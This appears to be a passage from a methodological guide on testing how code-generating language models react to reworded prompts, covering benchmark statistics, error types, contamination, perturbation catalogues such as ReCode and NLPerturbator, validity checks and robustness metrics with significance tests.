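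Here $\hat p$ is the measured share, $N$ is the number of tasks and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 84.7% to 93.9%. A second model that solves 140 tasks (85.4%) scores within it, so a lead of four or five points on HumanEval may be due to the choice of problems. Narrowing the interval to one point either side would take about 3,500 tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of some larger population, which HumanEval's are not, because a few researchers wrote them by hand.

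Runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so counting every run as a separate observation makes the confidence interval too narrow. Zeng and colleagues ran each of 69 tasks four times, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18.5% of the 276 runs. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of about 13.9% to 23.1%. They instead used a bootstrap over tasks, which involves drawing 69 tasks at random from the 69, with repeats allowed, recomputing the score, doing this many times and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. This gave an interval of 11.6% to 25.7%. With a fixed budget, a tester who wants a precise overall score should usually add tasks before adding runs, as long as each task has enough runs to tell a systematic failure from a chance one.

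### What kinds of errors models make

Studies report each type of error either as a share of all programs or as a share of failed programs, and the two percentages can be very different. If 90% of a model's programs are correct and 2% have syntax errors, syntax errors account for a fifth of the failures.

Early models often made syntax errors. Austin and colleagues found in 2021 that their smallest models wrote valid Python only about 80% of the time. For their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, over 63% of failures were programs that ran but failed the tests. In a HumanEval experiment in *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022), the largest CodeGen-Mono model made syntax errors in 6% of its programs, which was considered unusually few at the time.

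Veracode, a company that sells security tools for code, reported in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) that the share of generated code with valid syntax had risen from about 50% in 2023 to 95%. Its July press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), puts the share at "~100 percent". The test has 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, each of which asks the model to complete one function from a comment. The 50% figure is well below what Austin and colleagues found for Python in 2021, so the rise is probably steep partly because of which languages and models Veracode included.

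Other studies broadly support this. *CodeEval* (2026) found syntax errors in an average of 1.8% of answers to Python exercises. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) had models annotate programs so that a proof tool could check them, and found syntax or type errors in 27% of GPT-4's attempts and 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

Most failures are programs that run but give the wrong answer. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), wrong answers made up 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failures on contest problems and 80 of a Claude model's 115. The Claude model also had 31 compile errors, which the study links to long written reasoning that broke the answer's format. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) also found that wrong answers were the most common type of failure on contest problems, and that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro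 produced relatively few compile errors.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ClassEval-Pro*, asked five models to write whole Python classes, which bundle data with the methods that work on it. They examined 500 failures by hand and attributed 56.2% to faulty logic, 38.0% to broken dependencies (such as a method that expects a field under another name) and 0.6% to syntax. The last figure understates how common syntax errors are, because they chose only classes in which at least one method worked. That excluded most syntax errors, since a class that doesn't parse has no working methods.

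Basic mistakes persisted longer in compiled languages. Nearly half of the 52,669 compilation failures that Nogueira and colleagues collected were in Rust, which has the strictest compiler of the four languages they tested. Most of their models were small or from 2024 and 2025, and the newest, GPT-oss (120B), did far better. It made 102 compilation errors on the C++ problems, compared with 347 for GPT-4.1-mini and 2,486 for Qwen2.5 (14B) on the same problems. Missing imports were the most common fault for every other model but occurred once in GPT-oss's output.

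The causes of runtime errors also varied by language. Numeric overflow, where a result is too large for its type, caused 44% of the runtime errors in Rust and under 6% in each of C, C++ and Java. Rust stopped the program when this happened, while the other three normally continue with a wrong number, so the same mistake produces a wrong answer or has no visible effect.

Syntax errors can return when the prompt is long or the language is rare. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, tested 12 models on algorithm problems with long, deliberately unfamiliar descriptions. On the harder half of the problems, crashes accounted for 44.1% of failed test cases, wrong answers for 33.2% and timeouts for 22.7%. Nearly half of the crashes came from invalid code, because the program broke off early or contained ordinary prose. The models included some weak ones,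 such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Counting failed test cases rather than failed programs makes crashes look more common than they are, because a program that doesn't parse fails every case, while one with a subtle bug may fail only a few.

Rare languages are a more serious exception. *CangjieBench* (2026) tested GPT-5 on Cangjie, a general-purpose language with little public code. About 83% of the failures in direct generation occurred because the model used syntax from Python, Rust, Java or Swift. In *VeriContest* (2026), models had to write programs together with proofs of correctness in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. On the full task, syntax errors made up 94.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors but only 23.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Testers working in languages like these still need to measure syntax errors.

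Agents can compile and run their code before submitting it, so few of the remaining failures are build errors. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), where agents carry out software version upgrades, faulty implementation accounted for 58% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and build errors for 15%. Agents can also fail by not doing the work. For GPT-5.4, the largest category was missing implementation, at 36%, and in another 9% of failures the agent explored the code at length and then gave up.

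### What current models score

Top models have little room left to improve on the older benchmarks. Chen, Xie and colleagues report that, as of spring 2026, frontier models scored above 90% on HumanEval and MBPP, and the best agents scored above 75% on SWE-bench Verified. On their own benchmark of 300 classes, Qwen3-480B had the best pass@1 at 45.6%, although it got 84.2% of the individual methods right. A class averages about nine methods and fails if any one of them is wrong, so a model can get most methods right and still fail many classes.

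Multi-step SWE takes this much further. Its tasks include carrying a Lua interpreter through five versions of the language and speeding up a cryptography library one group of functions at a time. Each step starts from whatever code the agent left behind, and the agent has two to four hours for it. A task counts as solved only if every step passes. The five highest-scoring models in November 2026 were:

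| Model | Runs that solved the task (95% interval) | Tasks solved in at least one of four runs | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% (11.6–25.7) | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% (9.8–26.1) | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% (5.8–15.2) | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% (5.1–15.9) | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% (2.9–12.0) | 15.9% | 36.7% |

Errors carry over from step to step. Across the nine models Zeng and colleagues tested, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure. Agents rarely failed for lack of time, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit.

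*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, also from November 2026, gives partial credit, and here too the models earned much of the credit more often than all of it. Claude Opus 5.5 earned at least 0.4 of the credit on 83% of its runs and full credit on 26.6%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 78% and 23.4%, and no other model earned full credit on more than 8.6% of its runs. A leading model's baseline failure rate can be under 10% or over 80% depending on the benchmark, so a tester needs to measure it on tasks that resemble the intended use.

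### Contamination

All of these scores can be too high if the model saw the problems or their solutions in training, which is called contamination. GPT-5.2's recall of the parameter `edit_only` in SWE-bench Verified was a case of it. In the simplest model, a share $s$ of the tasks is memorised and always solved, and the model solves the others at its true rate $p$, so the measured score is

$$s + (1-s)\,p$$

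With $s=0.2$ and $p=0.6$, the score is 68% instead of 60%. Memorization also affects tests of robustness. If a reworded prompt no longer triggers the memory, and the model has to solve those tasks like any others, the score drops to 60%. The tester would record a loss of eight percentage points from rewording, although the wording makes no difference on problems the model hasn't seen. If the reworded prompt still triggers the memory, the model looks more robust than it would be on new problems.

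Sayeedi and colleagues looked for this kind of recall with pairs of classic problems that differ in one detail. A fast algorithm can solve one problem in each pair, but none is known for the other. For example, there is a fast way to colour a map with two colours so that neighbours differ, but no known fast way to do it with three. A model rewrote each problem as an unfamiliar story for up to ten rounds, until four other code models failed on it. Automatic checks ran a reference solution on the examples to confirm that the answers had stayed the same.

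Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on the easy problems and from 61.4% to 41.9% on the hard ones. On the easy clique problems (finding groups in which everyone is connected), models solved 99% in textbook form but lost 52.3 points when the phrasing was unfamiliar. Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise a problem instead of working out its structure. That probably explains part of the loss, but the rewritten problems were also long, averaging 378 words, and the procedure kept only versions that other models had failed to solve. Some of the loss would therefore have occurred even with problems that no model had seen before. A hand check of 480 rewrites found 20 that had changed the task or introduced an error, so a few per cent of the unchecked ones may also be faulty.

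The usual defence against memorisation is new material. Chen, Xie and colleagues took code only from GitHub repositories created since January 2025 and merged classes from different fields, such as a database query builder with a game inventory, so that the combination would be new even if the parts weren't. A date cut-off works only for models trained before it, and models released in late 2026 may well have seen code from 2025. Zeng and colleagues use public projects of any age, so they concentrate on the grading. Most of their tasks block internet access, the speed tests generate fresh inputs, and they changed the values and expected results in some public test suites. An agent that has memorised the published answers fails such tests, but one that remembers how the original project solved the problem still has an advantage, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out.

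## Choosing prompt changes and checking that they are fair

A tester who knows how often a model fails on the original prompts can start writing variants. The main danger is accidentally changing which program the prompt describes, because the tester may then count a reasonable answer as a failure.

### A catalogue of changes

Most of the examples below come from ReCode, which Wang and colleagues built from automatic transformations, and from *NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which relied on a survey of programmers. The two examples involving `n` come from *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The example with a vaguer requirement comes from the contest problem that Akli and colleagues altered.

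| Part changed | Kind of change | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Keyboard typo | `at least 4 characters` | `ar leasy 4 characters` |
| Characters | Missing space | `Write a function` | `Write afunction` |
| Words | Synonym | `find the index of` | `locate the index of` |
| Words | Wrong inflection | `to find all words` | `to found all word` |
| Sentence | Rephrasing | `words which are at least 4 characters long in a string` | `words in a string at least 4 characters long` |
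| Sentence | Command to question | `Print even numbers` | `Can you print even numbers?` |
| Function name | Naming style | `find_char_long` | `findCharLong` |
| Variable name | Capital letter | `string_sequence(n: int)` | `string_sequence(N: int)` |
| Layout | Docstring to comment | `"""Write a function"""` | `# Write a function` |
| Partial code | Swapped operands | `a < b` | `b > a` |
| Partial code | Different loop | `for i in range(len(s)):` | `while i < len(s):` |
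| Requirement | Deletion | `from 0 to n, including n` | `from 0 to n` |
| Requirement | Vaguer word | `integers` | `numbers` |

Some prompt changes require matching changes elsewhere. If a tester renames a function, the examples in the prompt and the unit tests must use the new name. Testers can change partial code only if the prompt contains some, and the prompts in HumanEval and MBPP don't include an unfinished solution. Wang and colleagues therefore added the first half of the reference solution to each prompt. They compared the altered versions with prompts containing the unaltered half-solution, not with the original prompts, because a model solves more tasks when it receives half the answer.

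Studies usually group changes to the description by size. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), for example, uses three kinds of character change, three of word change and one of sentence change. Testing each kind alone shows which ones cause failures, but a person in a hurry may well make several mistakes in one prompt. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) therefore uses single kinds of change as controlled tests and treats mixtures as more realistic.

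### Building ReCode and NLPerturbator

For ReCode, Wang and colleagues started from NL-Augmenter, a library for altering English text, and selected ten transformations that were likely to keep the meaning of a description. They added six for function names, six for the syntax of partial code and six for its layout. (They count more than 30 in total, but their appendix describes these 28.)

Many of the transformations make random changes at a rate that the researchers set. The keyboard-typo transformation alters each character with a probability of 5%, and the synonym transformations select words with a probability of 35%. A 5% rate produces roughly ten typos in a HumanEval description of average length, and most people would probably notice and fix some of them.

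For NLPerturbator, two researchers drew on their own experience and 43 papers about the robustness of language models to list 25 kinds of prompt change. They then showed programmers an example of each and asked whether it could occur when someone uses a model to write code. Of the 57 people who replied, 52 had done so themselves. "Yes" was the most common answer for 18 of the 25 kinds, with support ranging from 50.0% for repeated words to 96.2% for synonyms.

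The respondents rejected the other seven, which included shuffling the letters of a word and inserting a synonym next to the original word, as in "find discover". ReCode also inserts synonyms, so at least one of its transformations is unlike anything most of these programmers would expect to see. Chen and colleagues added the three combinations that respondents suggested most often, each pairing a keyboard typo with another slip. They also used respondents' comments to adjust details. For example, NLPerturbator repeats only words of up to three letters because one respondent thought that people only double short words.

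The survey shows which changes programmers find believable, but not how often they happen. Finding that out would take a large sample of real prompts.

### Random changes and searched changes

ReCode and NLPerturbator randomly choose which parts of a prompt to change. If the kinds and rates of change match what users do, the average result estimates how often the model fails in everyday use. A tester can instead try one variant after another, checking the generated code each time, until one causes a failure. This kind of search comes closer to estimating the worst case, which matters more if a failure would have serious consequences or if someone might provoke it deliberately. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) applied attacks from OpenAttack, one of several ready-made tools for this work, to the task descriptions of HumanEval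 and MBPP.

Paul and colleagues search in order of distance. They look up the nearest neighbours of each word in GloVe, a collection of word vectors computed from how often words occur together, and build variants by replacing up to five words with one of their five nearest neighbours. This gave an average of 236 variants per task. They sort the variants by their distance from the original prompt and send them to the model, nearest first, until the generated program behaves differently from the original one. If $d(x,t)$ is the distance between a variant $x$ and the original prompt $t$, they are looking for

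$$\Delta(t) = \min\{\,d(x,t) : \text{the program for } x \text{ behaves differently}\,\}$$

No variant closer than $\Delta(t)$ changes the program's behaviour, so a larger value means a more robust model. The search needed only about 14 or 15 queries per task and ended, on average, after two or three replaced words. The four models tested are all old, and the best of them is Gemini Pro 1.0. The result depends on how the tester measures distance. Of the ten measures that Paul and colleagues tried, only one, based on the language model RoBERTa, separated Gemini Pro from all three other models.

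A bigger problem is that words that occur together don't necessarily mean the same thing. In GloVe, the second-nearest word to "write" is "read", and the second-nearest to "character" is "protagonist". In one sample variant, the program has to replace "a specified protagonist while another character". Paul and colleagues acknowledge that they can check the validity of variants only informally. They deliberately keep misused words because users misuse words too, but hardly anyone would call a character in a string a protagonist.

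Searches also increase the effect of flawed variants. Suppose that 10% of variants accidentally change the task and are spread evenly over the tasks. With one random variant per task, they can affect at most about 10% of the results. A search that tries 20 variants per task would include at least one flawed variant in $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%, of tasks. Even ReCode, which requires a model to succeed on all five random versions of a prompt, would include at least one in 41% of tasks.

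Chance failures also become more likely as the tester tries more variants. If a model fails on 5% of its runs whatever the wording, testing 14 variants once each will produce at least one failure about half the time. The tester therefore has to rerun both the failing variant and the original prompt several times before attributing the failure to the wording.

Wang and colleagues left searches for prompt variants out of ReCode because they need a lot of computation and because it is hard to keep the resulting variants natural. A fixed random set also makes comparisons between models easier to interpret, because every model gets the same variants, while a search produces a different set for each model.

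### Checking the variants

Software can prevent some mistakes. ReCode uses the parser tree-sitter to collect the names of functions, variables and types from the prompt and the reference solution, and leaves those names unchanged in the description. Without this step, a transformation could turn the array `a[][]` into `[a][]`. But the step protects only names, not phrases like "at least", which can matter just as much to the task.

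Wang and colleagues then asked five programmers to compare 150 pairs of original and altered prompts and score the meaning of each pair as totally changed (0), slightly changed (0.5) or exactly preserved (1). For 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five gave a score of 1. The programmers also rated how natural 300 prompts looked, half of them altered. The unaltered prompts averaged 0.92, while the altered ones averaged 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP. Typos and stray capitals were the main reason for the lower scores.

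If the 150 pairs were spread over all 28 transformations, there were only about five for each, so the 90% figure can't show which transformations are unsafe. An extra blank line in the code almost never changes a task, so if the sample contained many such harmless changes, the riskier ones must have scored below 90%. The programmers also disagreed a fair amount, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 for meaning and 0.36 for naturalness, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

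Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for human judgment. Wang and colleagues used a language model to turn each description into a vector before and after the change, then compared the two vectors. On MBPP, the average similarity was 0.84 for replaced synonyms and 0.86 for added or missing spaces. These scores are almost the same, even though a wrong synonym can easily change what a program should do and a spacing change rarely does. Changing the case of two letters in the function name `intersperse` lowered the similarity to 0.21.

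For partial code, a tester can do better by running it. ReCode has a transformation that inserts "dead code", a block that never runs, using statements copied from nearby. In the appendix's own illustration, the altered code begins like this:

```python
    if False:
        break
    for i in range(len(s)):
        if s[i] == ch:
```

Python doesn't allow `break` outside a loop, and current versions reject the entire program even though this line would never run. The program therefore fails no matter what the model writes next. Wang and colleagues don't report how many variants have this fault. A tester could find these variants by attaching the second half of the reference solution to the altered first half and running the unit tests.

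Chen and colleagues were more thorough with NLPerturbator, since two of them inspected every variant. They called a variant effective if it contained the intended kind of change in the right part of the prompt, and natural if it looked like something a person might write. Effectiveness averaged 94.0% on HumanEval and 96.7% on MBPP, while naturalness averaged 86.6% on HumanEval and 91.8% on MBPP.

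Those averages cover very different results. Only 51.2% of the rephrased HumanEval prompts were effective, and in one case the software had just deleted "the" and a full stop. Ineffective variants make a model look less sensitive to prompt changes than it is. If half the variants are practically unchanged, the measured drop in accuracy will be about half the true one.

Synonyms were usually effective but rarely natural. Nearly all the survey's respondents expected people to use them, yet only 21.3% of the automatic synonym variants of HumanEval looked natural. For example, NLPerturbator replaced "odd" with "queer" in a task about the odd digits of a number. The researchers rewrote such variants by hand before testing any models, so the final set is better than the automatic variants that the percentages describe. In this task, they kept "odd" and changed "product" to "multiplication".

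Neither label directly covers whether the same programs are still correct after the change. One of NLPerturbator's 18 kinds of change deletes a preposition. In an invented task, this could turn "return the words without vowels" into "return the words vowels". That is an effective change and a believable slip, but it removes the requirement.

### Language models as judges

Checking every variant by hand is slow, so newer studies often use a language model. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered eight benchmarks, including HumanEval. They count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. This criterion suits code better than a general question about similarity, because it is close to asking whether the unit tests still apply. A language model judged 100 samples for each combination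 of benchmark and change. For the riskiest changes, such as typos and split words, three experts also labelled 35 samples per combination. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

This is much higher than ReCode's 90%, probably in part because ReCode's annotators had to judge whether the meaning was exactly preserved. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the paraphrases, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes. A high approval rate also isn't evidence of a good judge, because a judge that approved everything would have a 100% approval rate. The tester needs to know how often the judge agrees with people on a sample that includes many bad cases.

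*Edit Recommendation* (2026) describes a check of this sort for a judge that decides whether two editing requests would lead to the same edit. A person who couldn't see the judge's verdicts reviewed 50 pairs it had accepted and 50 it had rejected, and agreed with it on 93 of the 100. The judge voted three times on each pair. The person agreed with 95% of the unanimous verdicts but only two of the four split ones. Four pairs are too few to establish a rate, but having a person decide the split votes takes little work.

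People don't fully agree with each other either. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which isn't about code, two annotators and a language model judged whether altered texts kept their meaning. On the same scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two annotators' agreement with each other was 0.63. The model's agreement with them was 0.68 and 0.64, so it was about as good a judge as a third person would have been.

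Judges can also be sensitive to the wording of their instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low consistency between judge prompts that people considered highly equivalent. A tester who relies on a judge should therefore try at least two wordings and look at the cases where the verdicts differ.

### When the variant is at fault

ReCode's paper illustrates synonym substitution with an example that is a good test of what counts as fair. The original MBPP task is to find all words in a string that "are at least 4 characters long". The variant changes this phrase to "equal at least 4 character long" and replaces "string" with "chain".

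"Chain" is the smaller problem. It is the wrong term in English-language programming, but a real user might write it because the French and Spanish terms for a string, *chaîne* and *cadena*, literally mean "chain". Most programmers would work out what it meant. "Equal at least 4" is worse because a reader could wonder whether the words should have exactly four letters or four or more.

Whether a failure here counts as the model's mistake depends on the rest of the prompt. If an example in the prompt returns a six-letter word, a competent programmer would know that longer words count, and a model that returns only four-letter words has made a real mistake. If nothing in the prompt settles whether longer words count, the tester is wrong to reject either program. Even a real mistake on this prompt would be weak evidence about everyday use, since few people would write such a sentence.

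Model-written variants have subtler faults. *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* used GPT-4o to make HumanEval's descriptions more accurate. One description specified a "space-separated string of numbers from 0 to n, including n". GPT-4o changed "string" to "list" and left out "including n". The prompt still contains both details, because the signature gives the return type as a string and the example returns `'0'` for an input of 0, which would make no sense if `n` were excluded. But a tester who also removed the examples would remove the evidence that `n` is included. The study generated 12,834 variants and doesn't report having people check them.

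The same paper treats adding "Avoid the empty string" to a request for all prefixes of a string as a small change that keeps the meaning. Strictly speaking, the empty string is a prefix of every string, so the original description asks for it and only the example rules it out. With the addition, the number of correct programs rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. This increase may reflect sensitivity to wording less than the fact that the description no longer contradicts its example.

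A tester doesn't have to settle every such case. It is often enough to calculate the results with and without the disputed variants and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Rules for choosing a set

- Decide whether to estimate everyday failures or the worst case. For everyday failures, take the kinds and rates of change from real prompts if any are available. Otherwise, start with NLPerturbator's 18 kinds and make one or two changes per prompt. For the worst case, use a search and report how many variants it tried.
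- Put meaning-preserving and information-removing variants in separate sets and never average their results.
- Protect numbers, comparisons ("at least", "inclusive") and technical terms ("odd", "string") as well as names.
- Collect some paraphrases from people. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's paraphrases may make tasks easier by standardising the language.
- Check each kind of change separately. If a sample of 30 variants of one kind contains no bad ones, the true share could still be nearly 10%, which is acceptable for an average but not for a search.
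- If a language model does the checking, mix in some variants that are known to be bad and count how many it catches.
- Fix the set before testing any model. Afterwards, reread every variant that turned a pass into a fail, without looking at the generated code, and remove the bad ones for all models, including those that passed.

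## Scoring the effect of a prompt change

The tests produce a grid of passes and failures, with a row for each task and a column for each wording of the prompt. Different ways of turning this grid into a score can give very different impressions of the same model.

### Robust pass, robust drop and robust relative

Wang and colleagues defined three scores for ReCode that researchers still use. For example, *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applies one of them to a system that translates C into Rust. The scores depend on the model's worst result for each task. The tester makes $s$ variants of a prompt using the same kind of change, and the model counts as robust on the task only if it writes a correct program for every variant.

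Robust pass is the share of tasks on which the model is robust. If the model writes $n$ programs for each variant, the tester groups the first program for every variant, then the second for every variant, and so on. Let $r(x)$ be the number of groups for task $x$ in which all $s$ programs are correct. Then

$$RP_s@k = \operatorname{mean}_x\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-r(x)}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

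This is the pass@k formula with groups in place of single programs. Robust drop expresses the loss as a fraction of the score on the original prompts:

$$RD_s@k = \frac{\text{pass@}k - RP_s@k}{\text{pass@}k}$$

Robust relative counts changes in both directions. With one program per prompt, let $C^-$ be the number of tasks where the original prompt gives a correct program and at least one variant gives a wrong one. Let $C^+$ be the number where the original gives a wrong program and at least one variant gives a correct one. For $N$ tasks,

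$$RR_s@1 = \frac{C^- + C^+}{N}$$

Here is an invented result for 10 tasks with three variants each:

| Number of tasks | Original prompt | Variants passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pass | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | Pass | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | Fail | 1 of 3 |
| 1 | Fail | 0 of 3 |

The model solved five of the ten tasks on every variant, so robust pass is 0.5. It solved 8 of the 10 original prompts, so robust drop is $(0.8-0.5)/0.8$, or 37.5%. Three tasks changed from pass to fail and one from fail to pass, so robust relative is 40%. But the model passed $15+6+1=22$ of the 30 tests on the variants, so the average pass rate fell only from 80% to 73.3%.

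The average is the best guide to what happens when a user words a task once, provided the variants resemble what users write. Robust pass is more useful to someone who needs a task to work however people phrase it, such as a company that offers a coding assistant to thousands of customers. The robust drop of 37.5% is not the share of successes a typical user loses by rewording a prompt.

Adding variants can lower robust pass but never raise it. Wang and colleagues tried between one and ten variants per prompt for one model, and found that the drop grew with each addition but began to level off. They recommend five variants per prompt. Their headline figures use a much stricter test, because they combine all the changes of one type. For descriptions, a model must succeed on five versions of each of ten changes, so one failure in 50 attempts means it fails the task.

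Under this rule, CodeGen-16B-mono, a 2022 model, solved 50 of HumanEval's 164 original prompts but was robust on only 21 tasks, a robust drop of 58%. Its robust relative score was 35.4%, meaning that its result changed on 58 tasks. At least 29 of these must have been losses, but up to 29 may have been tasks that it failed with the original prompt and solved with at least one of the 50 variants.

The scores can also rank models differently. GPT-J, an older and weaker model, had the best robust relative score of the nine models on these prompts (11.0%) but one of the worst robust drops (70%). It solved only 20 original prompts, so few of its results could change from correct to incorrect, and it failed most of the other tasks in every wording. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores for reasons like this.

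They also noticed that robust relative rose from 27.9% to 35.9% between the smallest and largest CodeGen-mono models, and suggested that larger models may risk overfitting. Part of the rise has a simpler explanation. If every result were a random draw, two results would differ most often at a pass rate of 50%. The smallest model solved 23% of the original HumanEval prompts and the largest solved 30.5%, which is closer to 50%, so more of the largest model's results would be expected to differ by chance. The same effect makes a model that solves nearly everything look stable, as *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out for multiple-choice tests.

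### How chance lowers worst-case scores

Suppose a model writes a correct program 90% of the time, whatever the prompt's wording. If the tester runs each of five variants once, all five pass with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. Compared with 90% on the original prompt, this would appear as a robust drop of 34%, even though the wording has no effect.

More generally, let $p$ be the pass rate on the original prompt and $q_1,\dots,q_s$ the pass rates on the variants. The chance that one run of every variant passes is the product $q_1q_2\cdots q_s$. If the wording makes no difference, this equals $p^s$, and the apparent drop is

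$$\frac{p - p^s}{p} = 1 - p^{s-1}$$

With ten variants and $p=0.9$, it reaches 61%.

The problem is that the variants have $s$ chances to fail and the original has only one. The remedy is to run the original $s$ times too and require every run to pass. Its expected score is then $p^s$, and the corrected drop for a task is

$$1 - \frac{q_1q_2\cdots q_s}{p^s}$$

The corrected drop is zero when the wording makes no difference. Suppose instead that four variants still pass 90% of the time, but the fifth passes only 50%. The probability that all five pass is then $0.9^4 \times 0.5$, or 33%. The usual formula gives a drop of 64%, while the corrected one gives 44%. For a set of tasks, the tester should average each of the two all-pass rates across the tasks before dividing, because the ratio for a single task is unstable when $p$ is small.

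Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding to avoid this problem, which is reasonable for models that run on the tester's own hardware. At higher temperatures, and with services that don't offer greedy decoding, testers need repeated runs. *Code Roulette* (2025) uses several programs generated from the unchanged prompt as its reference, but it measures how different the programs look, not whether they are correct. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* includes a check at temperature 0.8 with ten programs for each original and altered prompt. It compares the passes and failures using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the edit had no effect.

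Ten runs per prompt are still few for judging one edit. If the original passes all ten runs and the variant passes six, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.087, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the variant passes only five, the p-value falls to 0.033. Testers can therefore detect an average effect over many tasks with far fewer runs per prompt than they need to say with confidence which prompts caused it.

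A cruder way to deal with noise is to ignore small changes. *CREME* (2025), which tries to make models more robust by editing their internal weights, keeps only the prompts whose pass rate falls by at least 0.3. A threshold like this doesn't remove chance effects if the pass rates come from a few runs. Suppose a model solves a task half the time under both wordings, and the tester runs each wording five times. The variant will meet the threshold 17% of the time, by passing at least two fewer runs than the original. Most of this apparent drop would disappear on a second measurement. A repair method tested on such prompts could therefore seem to work even if it did nothing, unless the tester first measured the drop again with new runs.

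Repeating the original prompt shows whether an edit had any effect beyond chance, but not whether the kind of edit matters, because any change of wording might have had the same effect. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in medical questions in *Compared to What?*. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender in 919 questions, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence, so there was no good evidence that it was especially sensitive to gender.

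Yang and colleagues recommend comparing a targeted edit with paraphrases that change a similar share of the tokens. When they applied this control to an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant. Similarly, a tester who wants to claim that code-generating models are particularly sensitive to function names would need to show that renaming the function causes more failures than an equally large change elsewhere in the prompt.

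Recent evidence suggests that these controls still matter for newer models. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, only one of the models compared, gpt-6-luna, changed its answer clearly more often when the options in a multiple-choice question were reordered than when the same question was repeated. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which asks models to identify the structure of prompts, found that drawing a different sample of outputs can be enough to change a conclusion. Neither experiment involved writing programs, so chance may matter more or less for code.

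### Flips in both directions

A flip is a task whose result changes from pass to fail, or from fail to pass, when the prompt changes. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the average score. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reprints ReCode results in which translating MBPP's task descriptions into another language and back lowered CodeGen-6B-mono's score only from 0.361 to 0.360. But 77 of the 974 tasks flipped, giving a robust relative score of 7.91%. These figures are consistent with 39 passes lost and 38 gained.

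Under greedy decoding, few of those flips would have occurred if Wang and colleagues had rerun the original prompt. The paraphrases therefore changed the results on individual tasks, but were about as likely to help as to hurt. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) treats this as an opportunity, since rewording a prompt may fix a failing program.

Comparing the two programs can suggest why a result flipped, but a visible difference between them doesn't show that the wording caused it. Akli and colleagues compared the programs for 52 LiveCodeBench tasks that a small Qwen model failed with the original prompt and solved after vaguer words replaced some of the original ones. They attributed seven of the successes to a changed function name that led the model to restructure its program, and five to less specific language about the algorithm that allowed a simpler method. They attributed only three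 to chance or an unclear cause. These explanations are plausible, but it would take a few more runs of both prompts to show which flips recur.

To test whether an edit does more harm than good overall, a tester can use McNemar's test. It ignores the tasks on which both prompts succeed or both fail, because they provide no evidence of a difference. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that the edit broke and $c$ the number it fixed. If the edit were equally likely to do either, each flip would be like a coin toss. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of code for data analysis, gives an exact form of the test that is equivalent to

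$$p = \min\left\{1,\; 2\Pr[B \le \min(b,c)]\right\}, \qquad B \sim \text{Binomial}(b+c,\, 0.5)$$

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a method fixes eight of 20 tasks and breaks one. The formula counts only those nine tasks and gives $p = 2(1+9)/2^9 = 0.039$. So even a small set of tasks can provide some evidence if nearly all the flips go the same way.

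The size of the drop alone is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. Suppose an edit breaks 12 of HumanEval's 164 tasks and fixes 3. The score falls by 5.5 points, and $p$ is 0.035. If another edit breaks 30 and fixes 21, the score falls by the same amount, but $p$ is about 0.26, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses an approximate version of the test for 27 combinations of prompt instructions on an extended version of HumanEval. It compares $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with a chi-squared distribution. For the edit that breaks 12 tasks and fixes 3, the approximation gives $p=0.020$ instead of 0.035, so the exact test is safer when there are few flips. Testing many kinds of change also produces false alarms, because about one in 20 harmless edits will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

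McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is not true if the tester includes several variants of each task. The study of data-analysis code handles this with the bootstrap described earlier, which resamples whole questions so that all the results for a question stay together.

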